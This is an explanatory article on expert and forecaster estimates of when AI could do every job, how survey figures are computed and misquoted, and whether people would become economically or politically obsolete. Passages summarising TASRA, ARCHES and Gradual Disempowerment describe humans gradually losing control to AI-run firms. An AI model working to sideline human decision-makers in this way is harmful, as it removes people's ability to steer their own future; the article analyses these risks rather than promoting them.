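# Expert estimates of the chance that human-level AI makes people obsolete, and how the figures are reported

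## What human obsolescence means, and who has been asked about it

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence is a state in which the world no longer needs human contributions. Some writers use the term to mean that people lose their jobs, others that people lose their say in how things go, and a few seem to mean human extinction. Someone who thinks job loss is likely can still find the idea of extinction absurd.

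Since 2016 several groups have collected estimates from AI researchers, and more recently from economists and skilled forecasters. The large surveys have questions about when machines could do every job, what would happen to work, or how likely AI is to end in human extinction or something about as bad, but none about the probability of "human obsolescence" in those words. A figure quoted as the chance that AI will make people obsolete therefore comes from a question about something else, and its meaning depends on which one.

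### Where the word comes from

The philosopher Günther Anders applied the word "obsolescence" to people before the present debate about AI, publishing the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* in 1956. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the book, along with a survey of thousands of AI researchers and a forecast of superhuman AI.

In spring 2023, Kelsey Piper and Ajeya Cotra named their new blog Planned Obsolescence. They wrote in *New blog Planned Obsolescence* that they wanted to make their thinking about the future of AI accessible to a broader audience. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to her introduction on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The one-line summary of her opening post, *What we're doing here*, describes the blog's aim as anticipating a world where AI might be "making all the most important decisions",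 and does not mention jobs.

The phrase "obsolescence regime" is harder to attribute to Cotra. Envisioning's newsletter issue *The Obsolescence Regime* (2024) uses it as a title but does not define it, and invites readers to spot the phrase and its meaning in a 90-minute panel from a New York Times conference. The listing for *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), apparently a recording of the same panel, includes Cotra among the speakers, which is weak evidence that she coined the phrase.

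A more economic use appears in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its introduction lists concerns about superintelligence ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to potential human extinction. The signatories endorsed only a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it, so the signatures don't show how many people expect obsolescence or how strongly they expect it. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, refers instead to "economic displacement and disempowerment".

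Displacement is much milder than obsolescence. An overview by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That would be a very large shock, but people would still do most kinds of work.

### Technical, economic and political obsolescence

People are technically obsolete when machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people can. The most exact definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sends to authors at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give two in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation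 of labor arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

Both definitions come with the same two instructions. The first is to ignore any part of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, where a machine might reason well and still not be accepted. The second is to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers are not forecasts of unemployment. Full automation of labor is reached once the machines could be built, even if nobody has built them and no worker has been replaced. Respondents have dated the two milestones decades apart, although the definitions seem similar, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

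Economic obsolescence means that people can no longer earn a living by working. This depends on what somebody will pay for. A machine that outperforms a cook does not put the cook out of work if the machine is illegal or has not left the laboratory, or if diners like having a human cook. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a group of corporations can sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans. People would then lose both their wages and what the paper calls trade leverage, the influence over those corporations that comes from having something the corporations want.

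*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models a similar idea. Several AIs compete for the cooperation of humans, who can work with only one of them. While the AIs depend on human help, competition protects people, because the AIs bid against each other until the humans receive the full value of what they supply. But that value falls to zero as the dependence ends, however many AIs there are, because competition can't create demand for human help. The result assumes that the dependence does end, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

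Cotra's summary describes political obsolescence, in which people no longer make the decisions that matter. Ministers, boards and voters may still exist and carry out their formal roles, but the outcome would be the same without them.

Some writers mix the different senses of obsolescence. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) has a section headed "Human Obsolescence", about the danger that people become irrelevant once AI outperforms them in nearly every intellectual and creative domain. This is close to the technical sense, except that it leaves out manual work. The section also describes people becoming passive recipients of products they no longer shape, which is closer to the political sense. It proposes developing AI systems that depend on human collaboration, so that human input keeps its value. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that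 corporations will face pressure to replace people with AIs, which is a reason to doubt that such systems would be developed without intervention.

None of the three senses of obsolescence is the same as extinction, which is the death of everyone. They are harder to distinguish from disempowerment, which is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. A society that has handed its decisions to machines, and could take them back next year, is politically obsolete for now but not disempowered, because it can still reverse the loss. A comment on the forum post *The last era of human mistakes* makes nearly the same distinction, between a future out of human hands, where human incompetence has stopped mattering, and a future out of human control, where people can no longer meaningfully choose what happens.

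### Three societies

In a country so rich that nobody needs to work, machines could run the farms and hospitals while every citizen draws an income from public funds. The citizens would be technically obsolete if the machines really were better and cheaper at everything. They would be economically obsolete only if nobody would pay them enough to live on. If they could sell their work but preferred not to, they would be more like comfortable pensioners. They would not be politically obsolete at all, provided that parliament still sat and the machines changed what they did whenever it changed a law. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is mostly concerned with what could go wrong, but grants that AI might create a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom. People could therefore be both technically and economically obsolete without any catastrophe, and many would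 be glad to live in such a country.

The serious disagreement is about whether such prosperity would last. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, contains a story that begins in similar conditions. Almost every job becomes automatable within a few years, average quality of life improves nearly everywhere, and many people leave work with enough severance pay to retire. But the companies closest to full automation are faster than the rest and prefer to deal with each other. Less and less of what they do benefits people, because they no longer need people to reach their production targets. Humans lose control gradually, without a revolt or any single bad decision, and never manage to agree on when to slow the process down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also raises the possibility that humanity will become completely reliant on AIs, even if the many unemployed are provided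 for.

Wages are not people's only source of power today, which gives some reason for hope. People also own land and shares, they vote, and the law protects pensioners who have produced nothing for twenty years. But these protections exist in a world where judges and police are human and taxes still come largely from human work. ARCHES argues that to replace them, the leading companies would have to provide social assistance and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

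It may not be enough for AIs to care about humans to some degree. In the *Mutualism* model, such AIs face a free-rider problem. A gift to humans from any one of them benefits all the AIs that care, so each prefers that another give, and an AI gives only if those that care more have already given everything they have. The stories and the model show that economic obsolescence can lead to political obsolescence, but not how likely this is.

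The second society has full employment, so its workers are plainly not obsolete in the economic sense. Its electricians may well have their jobs because no machine can yet wire an old house, in which case they are not obsolete in the technical sense either. But software decides which hospitals open and which firms get credit. It also drafts the laws, which ministers sign because its judgement has been better than theirs for years. These people are politically obsolete, although labor statistics would show nothing unusual.

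People who let software make decisions for them are also disempowered if they could not stop. If voters can have the software switched off and live with somewhat worse decisions, they have delegated. If hospitals and banks would collapse without it, voters may have the right to switch it off but cannot realistically use it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how a society might gradually move from delegation to disempowerment, as problems compounded by AIs become so complex that the only feasible answer is to rely on AIs even more. It may be hard to say exactly when that change happened.

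In the third society, machines could do everything, but nobody uses them, perhaps because the law forbids it or because people don't want to. Work and politics go on as before. Nobody there would say that humans have become obsolete, yet the society meets the definition of full automation of labor. So a researcher could consistently give a 90% chance to full automation of labor by some year and a 5% chance to mass unemployment by the same year.

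AI could also cause a catastrophe without making people obsolete. Someone might use an AI system to help design a pathogen that kills everybody, at a time when no machine can do an electrician's job. A dictatorship might use AI to watch its citizens while still needing them to work in its factories. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than half of respondents thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI strengthening authoritarian control, which could happen without machines being better than people at every job.

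### Credence and conditional probability

The surveys collect credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities. A researcher with a credence of 10% in some outcome thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. These figures are not measured frequencies, since there is only one future to observe.

Much of the argument about obsolescence is about conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing assuming that another has happened. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, breaks speakers' arguments into chains of steps and finds seven chains, from six speakers, that end with AI making humans obsolete. The steps are roughly these: AI reaches human-level ability across broad domains; humans then have no unique and necessary role; AI can copy itself and operate independently, or is simply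 the next stage of development; and AI takes over the dominant role on Earth. The analysis counts these arguments without assigning them probabilities, but it shows how many separate claims someone has to believe to reach that conclusion.

Suppose a person gives an 80% chance to technical obsolescence this century. If that happens, she gives a 50% chance to people being unable to live by their work, and if both happen, a 40% chance to machines making the decisions that matter. She could truthfully be quoted as putting the chance of obsolescence at 80%, at 40% (0.8 × 0.5, for the first two together) or at 16% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, for all three). The 16% leaves out the chance that political obsolescence happens without the other two, as in the society where electricians still have work but ministers have no power.

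Some questions also contain conditions that are easy to miss. AI Impacts asks for the date of HLMI on the assumption that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so a respondent who expects a world war should set that expectation aside. The question about full automation of labor did not include this condition.

Survey researchers then have to reduce many answers to one number. The median is the middle answer when all of them are lined up by size, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, mostly because of the one person who answered 82%. Both are honest summaries, but the headlines "researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 20%" would give readers very different impressions.

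### Who has been asked

Most of the figures in circulation come from AI Impacts, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run its survey four times. The Forecasting Research Institute takes a different approach with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it returns repeatedly to experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate.

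| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first survey | 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML |
| AI Impacts, second survey | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences |
| AI Impacts, third survey | October 5 to 24, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues |
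| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Repeated waves | Experts, superforecasters and the public |

Of these studies, a 2025–26 forecasting study on AI's economic effects comes closest to addressing economic obsolescence. AI Impacts deliberately left this out of its definitions by telling respondents to disregard adoption.

Only some of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 were asked when all jobs would be automated. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most questions went to a randomly chosen 5 to 50% of respondents, so that the survey could cover more topics without taking up too much of anyone's time. Grace and colleagues report 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation of labor. Because respondents were assigned questions at random, the smaller groups should still resemble the whole, though with more noise. Skipped questions explain little of the difference, since on average 96%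 of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Nearly all respondents were asked about the worst outcomes. One question was about extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The other was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions, one of them limited to the next hundred years. The median answers in 2023 were 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

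That second wording comes closer to political obsolescence than any other AI Impacts question, but it is still not very close. It joins two outcomes with an "or", so an answer of 5% could come from a researcher worried that everyone will die or from one worried that people will live on comfortably with no control over their future. Readers of the results can't tell which. The words "permanent and severe" also exclude a country that has delegated its decisions but could still take them back. Someone who thought that outcome almost certain, and everything worse impossible, should answer zero.

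## When machines could do every job

AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave very different dates for when machines could do all human work, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. In the latest wave of the survey, from December 2024, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2042. The 50% year for full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation, was 2098.

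| Wave | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 10% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | – | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

The last row follows an account of the 2024 results by Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site; AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. The other rows come from Grace and colleagues. The two sources differ by one year on the 2022 forecast for HLMI, which hardly matters in a forecast of this kind. Portfolio gives 2059, probably because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put HLMI 37 years from 2022.

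The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The expected wait for HLMI, counted from each survey, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the jump. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. AI Impacts has also kept the questions almost identical from wave to wave.

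The forecasts for narrower milestones make the trend harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI could do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, while the HLMI date moved earlier. This is odd, because HLMI would have to be able to do those tasks too.

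### From three answers to one year

The 2023 survey's result, 2047, came from a three-stage calculation, so no respondent had to give that year as an answer.

AI Impacts first collects three points from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.

The analysts then fit a smooth curve to those three points. The curve, called a cumulative distribution function, shows the probability the respondent gives to the milestone having arrived by any given year, so it starts near zero and climbs towards 100%. AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. It picks the two numbers that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities.

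Finally, the analysts average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on for n respondents, the combined forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%. Their average is 50%, so 2047 is the group's 50% year, even though one researcher is nearly sure HLMI will arrive by then and another is nearly sure it won't.

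The curve-fitting is flawed because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't, in general, pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on AI Impacts' website, Tom Adamczewski (2024) found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, though, the average hardly changed.

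### Asking for a year or for a probability

The way AI Impacts asks for the three points makes far more difference. Half of the respondents get what it calls the fixed-probabilities wording, where they see probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half get the fixed-years wording, where they see numbers of years and estimate a probability for each. The periods are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labor. Each person keeps the same wording for the whole survey.

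Respondents are randomly assigned one of the two wordings, so the answers of the two halves should lie on roughly the same curve. In 2023 they were far apart. Respondents who supplied the years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and those who supplied the probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

Adamczewski also tabulated the answers as people typed them, before any fitting or averaging of curves. These are the medians for 2023:

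| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labor | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The raw answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already differ by a factor of two, since one group reaches a 50% chance at 20 years and the other at 40. For full automation, the groups are closer at low probabilities, with a 10% chance 40 years away under one wording and 50 under the other.

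The same thing happens with a single job. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. But among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

In the fixed-years wording, someone who believes that machines will never do every job can say so by answering 0% three times. In the fixed-probabilities wording, they can only say so by entering an enormous number of years, and some people apparently did. The mean answer for a 10% chance of full automation was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40. These enormous answers might push the two averaged curves apart, but they can't explain the difference between the medians, which would be the same if those answers were smaller but still large.

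*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. They make the level of a forecast less reliable than the direction in which it changes. Even the longer of the two waits for HLMI in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. So researchers do seem to expect HLMI sooner than they did, though it is hard to say how long a wait they expected before or expect now.

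### A second analysis of the same answers

Adamczewski changed more than the curves. He put the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations into one pool, and he combined people's curves by taking the median probability in each year where AI Impacts had taken the mean. He also showed how widely the respondents disagreed. His results for the 2023 survey look quite different from the published ones:

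| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for full automation differs a little from the 2116 that AI Impacts published.)

The new 50% year, 2073, comes almost entirely from pooling tasks and occupations. When he kept them apart but made his other changes, the 50% years stayed very close to the originals. Using the median instead of the mean matters at the two ends of the forecast. In an invented example, five researchers give full automation a 0%, 0%, 2%, 5% and 60% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 13.4%, nearly all of it due to one person, and the median is 2%. For 2100, the same five give 5%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100%. One doubter pulls the mean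 down to 78%, while the median is 95%. A forecast made from means therefore reaches 20% early and 80% very late, in one case not until 2843.

He rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and that of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so a tenfold change in one person's answer barely affects the result. With the geometric mean of odds, the two results are about 3.2% and 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% can reduce the whole result to zero, and many respondents had answered 0% or 100%.

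He was much more certain that readers should see the disagreement. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large group put the chance near zero and another put it near 100%, so few people's estimates were close to the average.

The charts in the original papers can hide how much the individual answers vary. The shaded band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval, which measures how precisely the survey estimates the average. It is narrow because the survey had so many respondents. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

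Pooling tasks and occupations is harder to judge. Adamczewski argues that people will repeat a single number whatever researchers do, so researchers should supply a balanced one. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. He also notes that AI Impacts already blends its two time wordings, so it can't object to blending on principle. That is a fair point if the questions about tasks and occupations are two ways of asking the same thing. If respondents understood them as different events, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't estimate when either will happen.

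### The gap between tasks and occupations

As defined, the two questions look equivalent. If machines can do every task, they can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job or any other, so HLMI should bring full automation of labor with it. Full automation is, if anything, the easier definition to meet, because it requires only that somebody could build the machines.

Because HLMI would bring full automation with it, anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should give full automation at least a 50% chance by then. The respondents' combined forecasts have been inconsistent with this in every wave. They put the 50% date for full automation later than the one for HLMI by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

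The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found this the weirdest part of the 2023 results. He asked whether respondents really expected AI that does everything better than people to exist and then go more or less unused for several generations. On his reading, AI would be doing the AI research for two of those generations. He suspected that respondents hadn't thought very hard about it and had assumed that life would carry on at its normal pace. Both definitions tell respondents to consider only what is feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the result if they followed the instructions. Perhaps some didn't, since the word "occupation" may bring to mind licences, unions and people losing their jobs in a way that "task" does not.

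Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. They write that it would seem to be a framing effect if the two notions describe the same event, but that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than that. They also point to two differences in how the survey presented the questions. According to Portfolio, the researchers were still unsure after the 2024 wave and thought the differing definitions and wording might be part of the reason.

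One of the two differences is that only the HLMI question assumed undisrupted science. Leaving out that assumption could make the dates for full automation later, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation less than 20%. For the missing assumption alone to explain this, respondents would have to think undisrupted science less than 40% likely, and few AI researchers can have believed there was a more than 60% chance of a disruption that halts AI before 2047.

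The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before dating full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just said that machines won't match a good therapist until 2150 can hardly say that they will match everybody by 2060. Respondents asked about HLMI didn't have to consider such a hard case first. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some respondents about full automation without the occupation questions, or by asking about HLMI right after them.

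Other answers in the survey fit the earlier date better. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance AI had come in their own area since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years estimated for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 survey and far from the 93 years estimated for full automation, although it covers one area of AI at a time and ignores any acceleration.

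Respondents also had to suppose that HLMI already existed and estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions two years and thirty years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Full automation doesn't require AI to be vastly better at every profession, so if that is more likely than not within thirty years of HLMI, full automation should not come seventy years after it. This is only a rough check, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but the mismatch is large.

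The late dates are also unusual compared with other forecasts. Grace and colleagues list several based on people's judgement, including a median of 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median was 2039 in 2023 and had fallen to 2031 by 2025. None of these judgement-based forecasts was as late as the one for full automation. Some forecasts built on explicit models were as late, with results ranging from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. But many of these forecasts are about general or "transformative" AI, which need not be able to do every job.

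The gap between the two estimates means that neither year can be treated as the settled opinion of AI researchers on when people will be technically obsolete. It doesn't prove that 2042 is the better estimate. People may well be too quick to say "every task" when they have a few familiar ones in mind, and thinking about a surgeon or a truck driver first might make them more realistic.

### The 2026 expert panel

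The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel a related question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

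The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A world with AGI in this sense could still need every plumber and electrician it has, so the panel's date is not a date for technical obsolescence. The definition is also less demanding than HLMI in that the machine can be unable to do a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and can be considerably more expensive than a person. It is stricter in requiring a product that people can buy and performance at the 90th percentile.

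The 2050 date also depends on the panel ever agreeing, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting the date. Multiplying the 80% chance that the panel ever agrees by the 50% chance that, if it does, it agrees by 2050 gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation for 2065 gives 60%. Without the condition, the panel's even-odds year therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, perhaps in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. That is well after the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task and so includes physical work as well. The panel seems more cautious than those respondents but far less cautious than the ones who dated full automation.

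Some of the delay may come from the wording. Panelists were forecasting a verdict by their own panel, which might come years after the system does. The institute has confused the panel's verdict with the event itself before. It presented a figure of 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the figure was the average expert's estimate of the share of panelists who would say that the rapid scenario was the closest match. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel's first results, a reader thanks the institute for the correction.

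The panel does have the advantage of being recent. AI Impacts surveyed its respondents in December 2024 and published their answers more than 18 months later. During the panel's fieldwork, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark. The model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Nobody who answered in 2024 had seen a system like that, so the 2042 and 2098 dates can't reflect it.

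In early October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews ran a much smaller survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Of these, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought it would still take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than doing every task or every occupation. The result suggests that some researchers now answer differently, but the sample is too small and the definition too loose for it to replace the 2042 estimate.

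## Whether people would still be needed

The AI Impacts definition of full automation of labor leaves out adoption, so even if researchers agreed on a date for full automation, it would not be the date when people lose their jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the reverse of what the survey asked.

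Getting from capable machines to obsolete people takes several more steps:

1. Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
2. Firms adopt the machines.
3. Buyers do not insist on human work.
4. Wages fall below what people can live on.
5. People who have lost their economic weight lose their political weight as well.

The first four premises lead to economic obsolescence, and the last extends it to political obsolescence. Someone who rejects any of the later premises can accept the earliest date for HLMI and still expect people to keep an economic or political role.

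### Capability and adoption

No machine can do every task yet, so the first premise is a forecast. Some of the broadest evidence for it concerns office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI models did these tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed on most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

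That is fast progress, but the study counts work of minimally sufficient quality as success, while the premise requires machines to be better than people. The study also covers only tasks a language model could attempt, which excludes work such as wiring a house or lifting a patient.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo treats such gaps as a matter of how much computing it takes to close them. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing can replace the person, with computers controlling machinery where the work is physical. He asks what would follow if this replacement happened and computing power kept growing without limit, but he doesn't argue that the replacement will happen.

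Firms may have good reasons not to use AI even when it works. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists who expected modest growth from powerful AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to measurably raise productivity. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with about 10% of US working hours in 2030 and 40% in 2050, up from an estimated 3% in 2024.

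Restrepo gives another reason some adoption might never happen. Computing power is scarce at any given time, so it goes first to the work where it is most valuable. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an ever higher price for it, and he suggests energy, logistics and science as examples. Supplementary work, which may include hospitality, customer support and academic economics, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

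Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work will escape automation, but Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work "may never be automated". How much work remains unautomated depends on what future people want and how much computing power each job would take, and he doesn't estimate either.

Those who expect adoption reply that firms won't have much choice. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that a company that insists on human oversight will lose to competitors that hand decisions to AI, because AI systems work without rest and can be copied for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, with few equivalents for machines. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because students and firms that think machines will soon do a job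 stop investing in the skills for it, leaving fewer capable people to compete when the machines arrive.

The companies that build AI have already adopted it very quickly. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged, and AI agents in OpenAI's research organization did 5.7 workdays of work for each day that a person worked. These companies are not typical, since they make the tools and employ the people who are best at using them. A hospital or a building firm could take much longer. But slow adoption is a weak objection to the argument that people would no longer be needed, because that argument gives no date. Electricity took decades to change factories, but it eventually changed nearly all of them.

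### Buyers who want a person

Some buyers may want a person to do the work no matter how good the machine is. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI would make people obsolete, because it doesn't depend on any weakness in the technology. The AI Impacts definitions exclude such work, so the work could survive even if a forecast of full automation proved correct.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system performed as well as the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. These examples work well for medicine, where people mostly want to get well, but less well for a wedding singer or a football match.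 He accepts that people might continue to do live performance and hospitality work.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expect work to shift toward care and service jobs, which make up about 46% of the US labor force today. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects that share to reach 57% by 2050, and the share in skilled trades and industrial work to fall from 13% to 8%.

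A preference for people would have to be very common and very strong to keep a whole population employed. Buyers also need money, and if most of them used to earn it from work that machines now do, they may not be able to pay for human waiters. The remaining buyers would be those who own machines or land, and everyone else's income would depend on how much human service those owners want. So the argument for economic obsolescence allows for buyers who prefer people, as long as that preference isn't enough to support everyone.

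### When a wage is enough to live on

According to the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in the nineteenth century, two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Economists have long used this principle to answer the fear that better producers leave worse ones with nothing to do. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin describe a version of the argument in which people are to AI as ants are to people. An AI's time has other uses, so it might still gain by leaving small jobs to people.

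Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. It therefore makes sense for the person to cook. Her two meals save six minutes of the machine's time, in which it can write ten reports, whereas she could have written only one in her hour.

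An employer should be willing to pay her up to the cost of that tenth of a machine-hour. Assume that competition between employers pushes her wage up to this limit, that a meal costs as much as the machine time needed to cook it, and that she pays $200 a week for housing. Whether she can live on her wage then depends on what it costs to rent the machine:

| Rent for a machine-hour | Her hourly wage | Pay for a 40-hour week | Cost of 21 meals | Left after meals and housing |
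|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $800 | $210 | $390 |
| $100 | $10 | $400 | $105 | $95 |
| $10 | $1 | $40 | $10.50 | –$170.50 |

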